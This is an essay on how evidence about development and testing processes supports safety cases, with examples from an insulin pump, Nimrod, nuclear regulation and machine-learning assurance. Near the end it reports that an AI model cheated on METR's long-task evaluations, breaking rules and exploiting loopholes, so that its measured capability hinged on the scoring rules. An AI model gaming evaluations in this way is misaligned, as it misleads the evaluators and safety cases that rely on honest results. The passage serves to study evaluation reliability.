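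If four reviewers each read all the code and independently find half of the faults, together they would miss about 6%. If only one of them reads each line and an eighth of the code goes unread, they would miss about 56%, nine times as many. Real reviewers tend to overlook the same faults, so the true difference is probably smaller.

The paperwork could look much the same in both cases, with the same four names, a defect log and a signature. If the procedure requires four full readings at the set rate, the premise is now false, but an assessor can't tell that from a form with no space for reading times. If the procedure only recommends them, the premise is still true. The hurried team will also have a shorter defect log, which a careless assessor might take as a sign of good code.

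### Which steps teams cut

The evidence that teams cut corners in this way comes mostly from their own accounts. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. In one survey of 226 people from companies of different sizes and countries, time pressure was the most common obstacle to software reviews, cited 75% of the time. In a study of 31 developers at four companies, people who normally programmed in pairs tended to work alone when a release was near. A study of eight failed projects found that in six, overly aggressive delivery dates had led developers to leave out quality assurance practices.

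Testing is especially likely to run short of time because it comes last. If the designers of the pump finish three weeks late and the launch date stays the same, the testers lose three weeks, even though their own plan was reasonable. The same can happen to evaluators who get an AI model shortly before its release.

### Does pressure make the work worse?

Kuutila and colleagues also compared studies that measured results instead of asking for opinions. Seven papers found that time pressure raised efficiency, two found that it raised efficiency up to a point and then lowered it, and two found that it lowered efficiency. Nine papers suggested that time pressure reduced quality, and three suggested that it improved quality.

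The count on quality is less one-sided than it looks, because the review includes results whatever their statistical significance. Some of the nine losses and two of the three gains could easily be due to chance. The third gain is a simple correlation that does not adjust for other differences between projects. One study of a company with a fairly mature process found no support for the idea that rushed projects had more defects.

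The experiment closest to a code review is by Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014), in *Time Pressure*. They asked 54 students to review the requirements for a cash machine and, in a second session, for an online shop. The students looked for defects and wrote test cases at the same time. One group in each session worked under pressure, because the researchers multiplied its extra course credit by a factor that fell from 1.8 for finishing in 5 minutes to 0.2 for taking 85. The other group lost nothing by taking longer. Most students took part in both sessions, which gave 97 sets of results:

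| Average | Under pressure | Without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 |
| Test case score | 23.61 | 23.50 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.32 |
| Test case score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 |

The students under pressure clearly achieved more per hour. The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, so the experiment did not detect any loss of quality.

The 95% confidence interval for defects found runs from a medium-sized loss to a small gain, so a loss is still possible, and Mäntylä and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Defects per hour matter to a manager planning the work, but an assessor needs to know how many defects are left in the product.

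Students who spent longer on the task tended to find more defects, with a correlation of 0.43. Mäntylä and colleagues conclude that pressure reduces the number of defects found by leaving less time, not by making people less capable. If so, an assessor learns more by asking how long the reviewers spent reading than by asking whether they felt rushed.

Experience may matter too. Students who had worked in the software industry found 4.8 defects under pressure and 4.2 without it, while the others found 4.1 and 5.1. This difference between the groups could also be due to chance, but if it is real, a tight deadline is more worrying when the reviewers are inexperienced.

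The pressure in this experiment was mild. The students decided when to stop, and the points at stake were a small part of their grade. None of them had worked months of overtime. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend only moderate pressure, for limited periods, on well-structured tasks.

A stricter time limit did clearer harm in *More testers*, Mäntylä and Itkonen's experiment on manual testing with 130 students. Hurried testers each found fewer defects, though more per hour. Several hurried testers together could find 71% more defects than unhurried ones for the same total effort, although somebody would then have to sort out the duplicates. Mäntylä later acknowledged that the two groups had not worked under equal conditions. Still, the result suggests that a short reading time is less of a concern if the manufacturer added reviewers to make up for it.

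The type of task seems to matter as well. Kuutila and colleagues describe an experiment in which people writing database queries under a time limit were no faster and got fewer of the simple queries right. In a case study at a telecommunications company, time pressure was the recorded root cause of 40% of all defects but 70% of those in algorithms. The pump's dosing routine is an algorithm, so trying to save time on it would be a poor choice.

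Counting defects may also miss some of the harm. *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias* cites psychological research suggesting that pressure could make people look for evidence that supports what they already believe. A hurried tester might confirm that the pump does everything in its specification and never think to move the clock forward.

### The Nimrod safety case

The safety case for the Nimrod, the military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, shows that people can spend years on a project and still do very little of the real work. The fire started when fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. Haddon-Cave (2017) explains in *Zen and Safety Cases* that the fire was in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

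The official investigation, *The Nimrod Review*, appeared in 2009. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the safety case took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost over £400,000. These totals alone would not suggest that the work was rushed.

The work was far from complete. BAE Systems, which carried out much of it, left hazards "Open" and "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. It did not tell its customer, a team at the Ministry of Defence, how many hazards it had left this way. The Review's summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes both the customer and its adviser QinetiQ as having a false sense of security.

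Haddon-Cave attributed this less to a shortage of hours than to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that treated the safety case as paperwork and box-ticking. He concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if they had done the job properly.

In a later speech, published by Judiciary UK as *Piper 25*, Haddon-Cave listed cuts in the ministry's funding and a major reorganisation between 2000 and 2005 among the events that led up to the accident. He called them distractions, which is weaker than saying the analysts ran out of time or money.

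The case shows a weakness in the restated constraint question. A team that cut its analysis short out of complacency could truthfully say that no limit on time or money forced it to. An assessor should therefore ask first whether the team skipped, shortened or reordered anything, and then why. The reason still matters for deciding what to do next, because extra hours help a rushed team but do little for one that thinks it already knows the answer.

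Part of the premise was false as well. In a statement on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website, a company admitted "a number of failings in our application of our internal processes and procedures" during its work on the Nimrod safety review. An audit might have found some of these failings. But Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that Haddon-Cave also criticised audits of military safety cases for checking the process of producing them rather than their content. An auditor who checks only whether a hazard has an entry in the log will not notice if nobody has analysed it.

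### Records that reveal pressure

Total hours and cost can hide a step that got almost no time or money, so an assessor needs records for each step. None of the signs in the table proves that the work was bad, because each can have an innocent explanation.

| Record | Possible sign of pressure | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planned and actual hours for each step | Reading took 7 hours instead of 32 | Much of the code was unchanged from an earlier pump |
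| Waived steps | Managers approved several waivers just before a deadline | The steps did not apply to this product |
| Version history | The code changed after the review and nobody reviewed it again | The changes affected only comments |
| Attendance | Two of the four planned reviewers took part | They were ill, and equally good substitutes replaced them |
| Defect or hazard log | Many entries were still open when somebody signed it off | The team closed them later, with evidence |

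Comparing planned and actual hours works only if the plan was reasonable. If the manager had allowed 7 hours for reading from the start, the records would match. The assessor should also compare the hours with the procedure's reading rate and with earlier reviews of similar code.

Researchers have a simple measure for pressure that was there from the start. Kuutila and colleagues report that one group defined it as:

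(estimated time − time agreed with the customer) / estimated time

If the engineers estimate that the pump's software will take ten weeks and the company promises it in six, the result is 0.4. The estimate is the weak point. In one company, some engineers admitted that estimating had turned into guessing what managers and the customer wanted to hear. If the pump's engineers had guessed that their manager wanted six weeks and written that down, the result would be zero, even though they needed ten.

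Researchers have also used skin sensors and the wording of messages about software faults to try to detect pressure. When Kuutila and colleagues wrote, none of these methods could reliably detect it within a single project, so timesheets and version histories were still more practical.

Collecting detailed records takes time too. Habli and colleagues point out that the money spent on a safety case probably comes out of some other safety activity. Asking for the hours spent on each step makes sense only where the safety case depends heavily on the work, as it does for the dosing routine.

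### Why developers may not tell

A manufacturer has a reason to keep quiet about a rushed review, because admitting it could delay approval of the pump. The people who know most about the pressure may also have caused it. If the manager who cut the reading to 7 hours also signs the safety case, she would have to report her own decision.

Company culture can also keep pressure out of the records. Kuutila and colleagues describe studies of software companies that treated long hours as proof of commitment. In a company like that, a reviewer might finish reading the code at home on Sunday and not put it on his timesheet. The records would then show a shorter review than the one he did, with no sign of how tired he was when he did it.

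In one experiment, however, people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news and more likely to feel personally responsible for doing so. But telling a manager that a project is in trouble is easier than telling a regulator that the company's evidence is weak.

Even honest reviewers may not know how well they did. Salman and Turhan (2018) warn in *Effect of time-pressure on perceived and actual performance in functional software testing* that time pressure may distort people's perception of their own performance. So it is better to ask reviewers which parts of the code they read, and for how long, than whether they think the review was thorough.

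An assessor can make disclosure easier by asking every manufacturer for the same records and announcing this before the work starts. Disclosing the hours then does not look like an admission of fault, and the moderator knows to write down reading times. Disclosure is also easier if the assessor does not automatically reject a safety case because the work was short of time or money. The manufacturer can often repair the argument by having the reviewers do the missing 25 hours of reading and adding whatever they find to the log.

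## How the argument supports testing and other direct evidence

If the assessor gets good answers about the process, the people and the time, she can presume that the insulin pump's testers did their work properly. She still needs the test results to learn about the doses the pump computes, and the argument from development process helps her decide how far to trust those results.

Yuan and Kelly's schemes for formal verification and the two kinds of testing all ask whether somebody did the work properly, but the testing schemes also ask other questions:

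| Kind of evidence | Example for the pump | Question about how the work was done | Other critical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A proof shows that no dose will exceed maxDose | Is the formal verification properly performed? | None |
| Verification testing | 400 tests show no dose above maxDose | Is the testing properly performed? | How rigorous is the testing? |
| Validation testing | The pump operates safely in 1,000 person-hours of trials | Is the testing properly performed? | Does the simulated pattern of use match real use? Is the testing statistically significant? |

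The argument from development process answers the question about how the work was done and leaves the others open.

### The full argument for maxDose

With the critical questions written out as premises, the argument from testing is:

- Premise 1: in 400 tests, the pump never computed a dose above maxDose.
- Premise 2: the testers performed these tests properly.
- Premise 3: the tests were rigorous enough.
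- Conclusion: so, presumably, the pump will never compute a dose above maxDose.

The argument from development process supports premise 2:

- Premise: the testers used the company's test procedure for all 400 tests.
- Unstated link: people who follow this procedure usually test properly.
- Conclusion: so, presumably, the testers performed these tests properly.

Nothing in the second argument is about doses. Inexperienced or hurried testers would be a reason to doubt premise 2, but not to think that the pump exceeds maxDose.

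Testing can mislead in many ways, and process evidence helps with only some of them. The table uses six examples from *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues. One involves the oracle, which is whatever decides whether a test result is correct. For the pump, the oracle could be a small program that compares each dose with maxDose.

| What goes wrong | How far process evidence helps |
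|---|---|
| The testers use a different version of the software | A log can show the version used in each test |
| The testers don't follow the procedure | Records made during each test, or a witness, can show what they did |
| Somebody corrupts the results before the analysis | The assessor can compare the original files with the report |
| The oracle is faulty | Records can show that somebody checked it, but not that it is right |
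| The test cases miss part of the safety requirements | Records can show that somebody reviewed the cases, but the assessor has to read them |
| The tests exercise too little of the software | The assessor needs a measurement of coverage |

*Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) connects process evidence to test results in the same way. The claim is that an air-to-air missile's software will not launch the missile prematurely. Part of the evidence is black-box testing, in which testers compare the software's outputs with its requirements without looking at the code.

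A separate process argument supports these test results. The argument is that the testers were competent and independent of the designers, that they created, ran and analysed the tests systematically, and that each test can be traced to a safety requirement. One item of evidence is that they ran the tests on the final code and the actual hardware.

A process argument also supports the mathematical analysis of the missile's software. Mathematicians make mistakes in proofs, so an assessor needs some reason to trust the people who built the model and checked the proof.

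Habli and colleagues want the rigour of each activity to depend on how heavily the safety argument relies on its results. If the 400 tests were the only evidence about maxDose, the pump's manufacturer would need much better records of those tests than if it also had a proof.

### How much difference it makes

An invented example shows how process evidence changes the value of test results. In this example, a "fault" is a defect that can make the pump compute a dose above maxDose.

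- d = 0.2 is the probability, before any tests, that the software has such a fault.
- s = 0.01 is the chance that one sound test reveals the fault, if there is one.
- n = 400 is the number of tests.
- q is the probability that the testers did the testing properly.

We assume that if the testers did not test the pump properly, every test passes whatever the pump does, as would happen if the test oracle accepted any dose.

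Software with a fault can pass all 400 tests in two ways. The testing may be sound but miss the fault every time, which has probability q(1 − s)ⁿ. Or the testing may be unsound, which has probability 1 − q. The total probability of 400 passes, given a fault, is therefore:

L = q(1 − s)ⁿ + (1 − q)

Software without a fault always passes. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, then gives the probability of a fault after 400 passes:

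dL / (dL + 1 − d)

If q is 0.6, L is 0.6 × 0.018 + 0.4, or about 0.41. The probability of a fault is then 0.082 / (0.082 + 0.8), or 9.3%. The table gives the results for other values:

| Tests, all passed | q = 0.6 | q = 0.95 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 13.4% | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| 400 | 9.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Unlimited | 9.1% | 1.2% | 0% |

With 400 tests, raising q from 0.6 to 0.95 cuts the probability of a fault from 9.3% to 1.6%. Running another 400 tests at q = 0.6 would cut it only to 9.1%, and further tests would barely lower it. More tests make it less likely that sound testing missed a fault, but they don't help if the testing was unsound. A hundred tests at q = 0.95 lower the probability of a fault slightly more than any number of tests at q = 0.6.

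If the team never tested the pump, q makes no difference, because an assessor learns nothing about the pump from knowing that the team would have tested it well.

The 400 passes also make it slightly less likely that the testing was sound, because unsound tests always pass, while sound ones might have found a fault. At q = 0.6, the probability that the testing was sound falls to about 55%.

The assumption about unsound tests is pessimistic, because testers who skipped half of the cases might still have found the fault with the other half. An assessor also can't read a value like 0.95 off a training record, and has to judge how much a particular weakness should lower q. The example is therefore more useful for deciding whether to ask for more tests or for better evidence about the existing ones than for its exact numbers.

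### What good testing records cannot show

Even at q = 1, the result depends heavily on s, which reflects how well the tests cover the software. Suppose the pump exceeds maxDose only when its battery is almost empty, and the testers ran every test on a full battery. Then s is zero, and 400 perfectly executed tests leave the probability of a fault at 20%. If s is 0.0001, the tests reduce that probability only to 19.4%.

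Yuan and Kelly mention several ways to judge coverage. Testers can choose inputs at the edges of each permitted range, where mistakes are common, or measure how many of the program's statements and branches the tests exercised. If a test procedure requires a certain coverage, following it is some evidence that the tests achieved it. But the assessor can usually ask for the measured figure, which is better evidence.

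Validation testing has a similar problem with realistic conditions. Yuan and Kelly warn that the pattern of use in such tests often comes from experience with other systems. The pump's testers might base theirs on adults who eat at regular times, although many wearers will be children who eat at irregular times and run around between meals. The testers could follow their procedure exactly for all 1,000 person-hours and still learn little about how the pump will work for children.

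Process evidence about testing also can't show that the specification is correct. The braking system of the Lufthansa A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 stayed off until both wheels were on the ground, as its specification required.

The delay used up a lot of runway. Kelly's *Fundamental Principles of Software Safety Assurance* gives an approximate reconstruction in which the aircraft touched down at 170 knots, about 750 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. Braking began 12 seconds later (Yuan and Kelly say about nine), after another 950 metres. By then the aircraft had slowed only to 154 knots, and it reached the end of the runway at about 70 knots.

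The specification was not the only cause. Kelly notes that the wind had shifted from a crosswind to a tailwind, that air traffic control had not told the pilots, and that there was standing water on the runway. Without the tailwind and standing water, the pilots might have been able to stop despite the delay.

An engineer testing the braking software against its specification before the accident could have simulated a landing on one wheel, seen the brakes stay off, and correctly recorded a pass. Better records of her work would have given an assessor more reason to believe that the software met its specification, but the fault was in the specification.

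For the pump, the equivalent mistake would be setting maxDose too high for some wearers. The manufacturer could use the argument from development process to support its choice of maxDose, for instance by showing that diabetes specialists had followed a recognised method. That would be a separate argument about a different activity, and records of the 400 tests would not support it.

### Why process evidence is not another leg

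Safety engineers call each line of evidence for a claim a "leg". Bloomfield and Littlewood compare using several legs to the idea that two heads are better than one (*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*). If one leg turns out to be weak, the others still support the claim.

Yuan and Kelly's scheme for combining diverse evidence has the strict premise that each item supports the claim by itself. Its critical question is whether the items are independent. Following Weaver and colleagues, they distinguish two kinds of independence. Items can rest on different theories, as testing and static analysis do, because testing runs the program and static analysis does not. Items can also apply the same theory by different means, as a human code review and an automated code analyser do, but this usually gives less protection than using different theories.

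The 400 tests and the proof about maxDose fit this scheme, because each would be some evidence for the claim without the other. The records of how the testers worked do not fit it, because without the tests they would be no evidence about maxDose. This is why q makes no difference in the row for no tests.

Treating these records as another leg also counts them twice. Suppose a safety case gives a 0.4% chance of a fault after testing, then presents the testers' training and procedures as evidence for reducing that figure. But the 0.4% already assumes perfect testing. The records are a reason to accept a figure close to 0.4% instead of 9.3%, but they can't justify a figure below 0.4%.

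A code review can be a leg, because the reviewers examined the software and the programmer corrected the faults they found. The records of the review, which show how long the reviewers spent and what training they had, give reasons to trust that leg.

### When a second leg adds little

Two real legs may still share a weakness. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied this with a mathematical model of a system that must act on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system. The claim is that the system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. An expert's confidence is the probability she gives to this claim, and her doubt is the rest.

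One leg of the argument is a long series of tests without a failure, and the other is a successful verification of the system against its specification. The model assumes that every test passes if the test oracle is wrong, and that every system passes verification if the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright expect doubts about the two to go together, since someone who distrusts the specification will probably distrust an oracle too.

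In their most encouraging example, the expert's doubt is 0.12 after seeing either leg alone and 0.045 after seeing both. Multiplying the two single-leg doubts would give 0.014, which is far too optimistic even here.

This example is also unusually favourable. The expert gives a 35% probability to a wrong specification and a 50% probability to a wrong oracle. If the two errors were independent, the probability of both would be 17.5%, but the example uses only 10%. Littlewood and Wright describe the association as positive, although these figures make it negative. If we raise the 10% to 25%, so that the association is positive and equally large, their formula gives a doubt of about 0.09 with both legs. The second leg then removes only about a quarter of the doubt.

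In another of their examples, the two kinds of error are positively associated. The expert gives each kind a probability of 20% and both together 10%, whereas the probability of both would be 4% if they were independent. Testing alone leaves a doubt of 0.074, and adding the verification reduces it only to 0.062.

A second leg can even lower confidence. In a further example, the expert starts with a confidence of 0.8001 in the claim:

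| Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 |
| Successful verification only | 0.9659 |
| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 0.9996 |
| Both | 0.9671 |

Good test results and a successful verification each raise the expert's confidence when considered alone. But if she already has the test results, learning that the system also passed verification lowers her confidence from 0.9996 to 0.9671.

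This happens because the expert starts out almost certain that the system is imperfect. Verification against a correct specification would therefore nearly always find a fault, whereas any system would pass verification against a wrong one. A successful verification thus raises the probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle almost certainly is too, so the 10,006 tests become much less convincing.

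Even without verification, test results can arouse suspicion in the same way. In one example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce the expert's confidence from 0.996 to 0.668. Her initial beliefs imply that even a system good enough to meet the claim would probably fail about seven times in that many tests, so the absence of failures raises the probability of a faulty oracle from 0.6% to 47%.

These last two examples are extreme. Littlewood and Wright found them by computer search, and they acknowledge that real experts may not hold such beliefs. The examples show that such results are possible, but not how common they are. Littlewood and Wright never found an example in which adding tests to a successful verification lowered confidence, and they suspect that their model rules it out.

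Littlewood and Wright say that evidence about the people who did the work would clearly matter in practice, but their model leaves it out. This evidence would probably enter the model through the expert's beliefs about the oracle and the specification. After 17,921 passes, for example, she would want to know who wrote the oracle and whether anybody had tested it by giving it a wrong result. Good answers would make the perfect score more believable.

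### Separate confidence arguments

Hawkins and colleagues separate the safety argument, which covers the system and its hazards, from the confidence argument, where process evidence belongs. They complain that developers usually mix the two and include anything that might bear on safety. The result is often a long, rambling argument whose gaps are hard to see.

Engineers connect the safety argument to the confidence argument by marking links in the safety argument's diagram with small black rectangles, called assurance claim points. A point can mark a link between a claim and the smaller claims that support it, between an argument and its context (such as a list of hazards), or between a claim and its evidence. Each point has its own part of the confidence argument.

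For maxDose, one would go on the link between the claim and the report of the 400 tests. The manufacturer then has to show that the report is trustworthy and that it is appropriate evidence for this claim. Records of how the testers worked help to show the first, while the second depends partly on the tests' coverage and how realistic their conditions were. Hawkins and colleagues treat these issues separately because trustworthiness is generally easier to argue for. If the two were combined, a manufacturer with excellent test logs might never discuss what the tests left out.

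The confidence argument must also identify the remaining gaps in knowledge and explain why they are acceptable. A gap may be acceptable because filling it is unlikely to reveal evidence against the claim, or because the rest of the safety case hardly depends on it. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with their own example of an insulin pump. The word processor might have corrupted the pump's design document, but nobody has reported that word processor corrupting documents. Testing and analysis of the finished pump should also reveal any serious mistake in the document.

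If a gap is unacceptable, the manufacturer can change the design, restrict how people use the product, add an independent source of evidence, or obtain more evidence for the confidence argument. Suppose nobody recorded which version of the software the 400 tests used. The manufacturer could repeat the tests and record the version, or add a mechanical limit on the size of each dose so that safety depends less on the software.

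The method takes a lot of work. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a large safety case may not have room for a confidence argument at every link, in which case developers should start with the links that matter most for reducing risk. They report clearer and shorter safety arguments, but only from preliminary experience, and their published example is hypothetical.

They also leave it to others to quantify confidence. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a method that uses the way a safety case breaks claims into smaller ones. Littlewood and Wright's examples are a reason for caution with any such method, because some results of their own simple model surprised them.

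### Should a good process also lower d?

So far, process evidence has changed only q. Someone could object that a good process should also lower d, the probability of a fault before any tests, because a company that designs and codes carefully should produce fewer faults. A report on nuclear software published by ONR, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes it as widely accepted that assessors can't rely only on verifying and testing the finished code. One reason it gives is that the quality of specification, design and coding has an important effect on the result.

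The objection is right, but Yuan and Kelly's scheme accommodates it because activity A can be coding as well as testing. Evidence that programmers wrote the dosing routine properly is a reason to lower d, so it has some value even if nobody has tested the pump. Evidence that testers worked properly is a reason to raise q.

If good design and coding halve d from 0.2 to 0.1, the results after 400 passes are:

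| | q = 0.6 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.2 | 9.3% | 1.6% |
| d = 0.1 | 4.4% | 0.7% |

Halving d roughly halves the final probability of a fault. A better design process would have to cut d from 20% to about 4% to lower that probability as much as raising q from 0.6 to 0.95 does.

It is hard to know how far to lower d, because the evidence on how much process improves software is mixed. A manufacturer will be tempted to lower it a long way when testing cannot reach the required standard. Habli and colleagues cite an estimate by Butler and Finelli that demonstrating a failure rate below one in a billion hours would take 114,155 years of testing. Since nobody can test for that long, developers point to the process for the highest assurance level instead. Habli and colleagues think that deriving a failure rate from the quality of the process is almost impossible to justify.

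A cautious assessor could lower d a little for a good process and raise it more readily for a bad one. A single discovery can affect both d and q. If the testers loaded the wrong version of the software, q falls for that set of tests. The mistake also suggests that the company keeps poor track of its versions. That is a reason to raise d, because a programmer there might have corrected a fault in one version and released another without the correction.

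### The British nuclear approach

Britain's nuclear regulator asks for evidence about production together with an independent assessment. Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK*, explains that one of ONR's safety assessment principles, ESS.27, calls for a "multi-legged" justification of computer-based safety systems. It has two parts:

- Production excellence: the applicant demonstrates excellence in every aspect of production, from the first specification to the finally commissioned system.
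- Independent confidence-building measures: people independent of production assess the software, using different techniques from those used in production.

The approach dates back to at least 2008, when the regulator's guide *Computer Based Safety Systems* listed "production excellence" and "multi legged procedure" among its keywords. ONR's 2023 edition, current in 2026, has no technical changes from the previous edition.

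Unlike process evidence used as a leg, production excellence covers much more than the records of one set of tests. It includes specification, design and coding, so it can lower d as well as raise q for the manufacturer's own tests. The independent measures then produce new evidence about the software. EDF Energy's (2012) safety report for a reactor design by EDF and AREVA applies both parts and includes statistical testing, in which testers estimate how often the software fails from a large sample of realistic inputs.

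Regulators have also considered using the independent measures to estimate failure rates. A research report for ONR recommends guidance on how these measures can support best estimates for software in a plant's overall risk calculations.

The pump example shows the value of a second, independent team. Suppose this team runs its own 400 tests, and the assessor has no better evidence about its work than about the first team's, so q is 0.6 for both. If all 800 tests pass and the teams' mistakes are independent, the probability of a fault falls from 9.3% to 4.0%. If the first team had run all 800 tests itself, with the same results, the probability would fall only to 9.1%.

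This benefit depends on what the teams share. If a faulty oracle is the only thing likely to make the testing unsound, and the second team borrows the first team's oracle, the probability stays at 9.1%. An assessor should therefore ask where the independent team got its oracle and test cases, as well as whether its members work for a different company.

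## The argument in safety cases for AI systems

Code reviews and assurance levels depend on people writing down what a system should do and then writing code that does it. Machine learning changes both steps. To build a pedestrian detector for a car, developers collect images, label the pedestrians in them and run a training program. The program adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the detector's output matches the labels, so nobody writes a rule for recognising a pedestrian.

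Suppose the insulin pump's manufacturer replaces its formula for predicting blood sugar with a model trained on the records of 5,000 wearers. Four engineers can still review the few hundred lines of code that run the model. But its predictions depend on a million weights, and the engineers would learn almost nothing from reading them.

Coverage measurements also become much less informative. A simple neural network multiplies and adds in the same loops for every input, so one test can exercise nearly every line of its code. A detector that misses every child in a wheelchair would get the same coverage as a good one.

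Written requirements are still useful but incomplete. A company can require its detector to find every pedestrian within 50 metres, but it can't list everything a pedestrian might look like. The training images supply some of that missing detail, so an assessor needs to know how the developers chose and labelled them.

### Processes for machine-learned components

The best-known method is *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), which Hawkins and colleagues at York published in 2021. It has six stages, in which developers define the component's scope, derive its safety requirements from those of the whole system, prepare the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. At each stage they also write the matching part of the safety argument. For the data stage, for example, they have to argue that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

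For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. It covers safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring on the road, and calls for an assurance argument. In aviation, the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have been writing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which was still a draft in 2025. A safety case that relies on a draft should name the version. For medical devices, regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain issued ten guiding principles in 2021, one of which is to keep training data and test data independent.

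These processes leave many decisions to the developers. AMLAS requires them to justify their choice of data but does not specify how many images they need or what error rate is acceptable. Two teams can follow it and do work of very different quality, so "we followed AMLAS" is a weaker premise than "we followed the company's inspection procedure".

The verification stage is a good example:

- Premise: the team used the AMLAS verification stage to verify the pedestrian detector.
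- Conclusion: so the team properly verified the detector.

AMLAS calls for keeping the verification data from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to those examples. Suppose the detector misses no pedestrians in 3,000 new images. If the images were a random sample of what the car will meet, the team could be 95% confident that the detector misses a pedestrian in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 images.

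Applicability depends on where the car will drive and whether the model will change. If the team derived its requirements for city crossings, the verification doesn't cover a car sold for country roads. It also doesn't cover a detector that keeps learning after the sale, because the model in use is no longer the one the team verified.

Experience matters because it is easy to separate training and verification data incorrectly. An inexperienced team might randomly divide frames from the same videos between the two sets. Every verification image would then be new, but many would be nearly identical to training images taken a fraction of a second earlier. Someone who had made this mistake before would separate the data by journey.

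A tight budget can also undermine this step. If the detector fails, the team should retrain it and test it on new images, but those cost money to collect and label. A team that reuses the same 3,000 images for its tenth attempt has in effect selected a model that does well on those images.

### Evaluations of frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that their developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. This is harder to explain for a frontier model than for a pedestrian detector, because a frontier model has many uses and nobody can give a short list of its hazards.

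One common approach is to argue that the model cannot do some dangerous thing, such as carry out a long cyberattack without human help. The evidence comes from evaluations, in which people give the model tasks and score the results. AI companies have started to standardise this work. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company policies call for evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities, typically during training and both before and after deployment. A safety case can then argue:

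- Premise: a standard evaluation protocol was used.
- Conclusion: so the evaluation was properly carried out.

Anthropic, a leading AI company, disclosed in July 2026 that it had misconfigured some of its evaluations, so an assessor can't take this conclusion for granted.

Companies also cite broader standards. OpenAI lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach to frontier risk. That standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work in general, so complying with it would be little evidence that anyone ran a particular cyber evaluation well. The applicability question is meant to identify this kind of mismatch between the activity a standard covers and the activity being assessed.

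### When a model outgrows its test

METR's own protocol is probably the best known. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then have the model attempt the tasks and fit a curve for its chance of success. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours is:

1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

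The number β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The method works well when h lies within the range of the tasks. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it used for this chart. The suite had 228 tasks after METR (2026) enlarged it in January, and only 31 of them took 8 hours or longer.

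A simplified calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose all 31 long tasks take exactly 8 hours, β is 1 and we ignore the shorter tasks. For a model that solves 25 of the 31, the estimated horizon is 33 hours, and for one that solves 28 it is 75 hours. Three additional successes more than double the estimate, although neither model has attempted a task longer than 8 hours.

The human times are uncertain too. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggests that correcting for this could lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, but it cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

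A model's behavior can also make the protocol stop working. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Under that rule the horizon was 11.3 hours. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours.

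A run in which the model cheats is weak evidence of whether it could have done the task honestly. An evaluator could therefore follow the normal rule for scoring such runs exactly, document everything perfectly and still record an unreliable figure of 11.3 hours. The choice of rule hardly matters if cheating is rare, but with GPT-5.6 Sol it changed the result by a factor of more than twenty. The normal rule may also understate what the model can do, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety case that argues from inability. METR dealt with this properly by stating that the measurement depends heavily on how it detects and treats cheating.

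Even a sound measurement may not apply to the claim in the safety case. METR's tasks are mostly about software and research. Another METR note, from January (METR, 2026), reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to use a computer visually. A model with a 10-hour horizon on software might therefore manage only 6 to 15 minutes on those. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own real work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its capabilities index.

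Evaluators can extend a protocol, as METR has done. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The protocol now applies better to the newest models, but the new tasks take more judgement to score, and the evaluators have less experience with them.

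### Skill in drawing out capabilities

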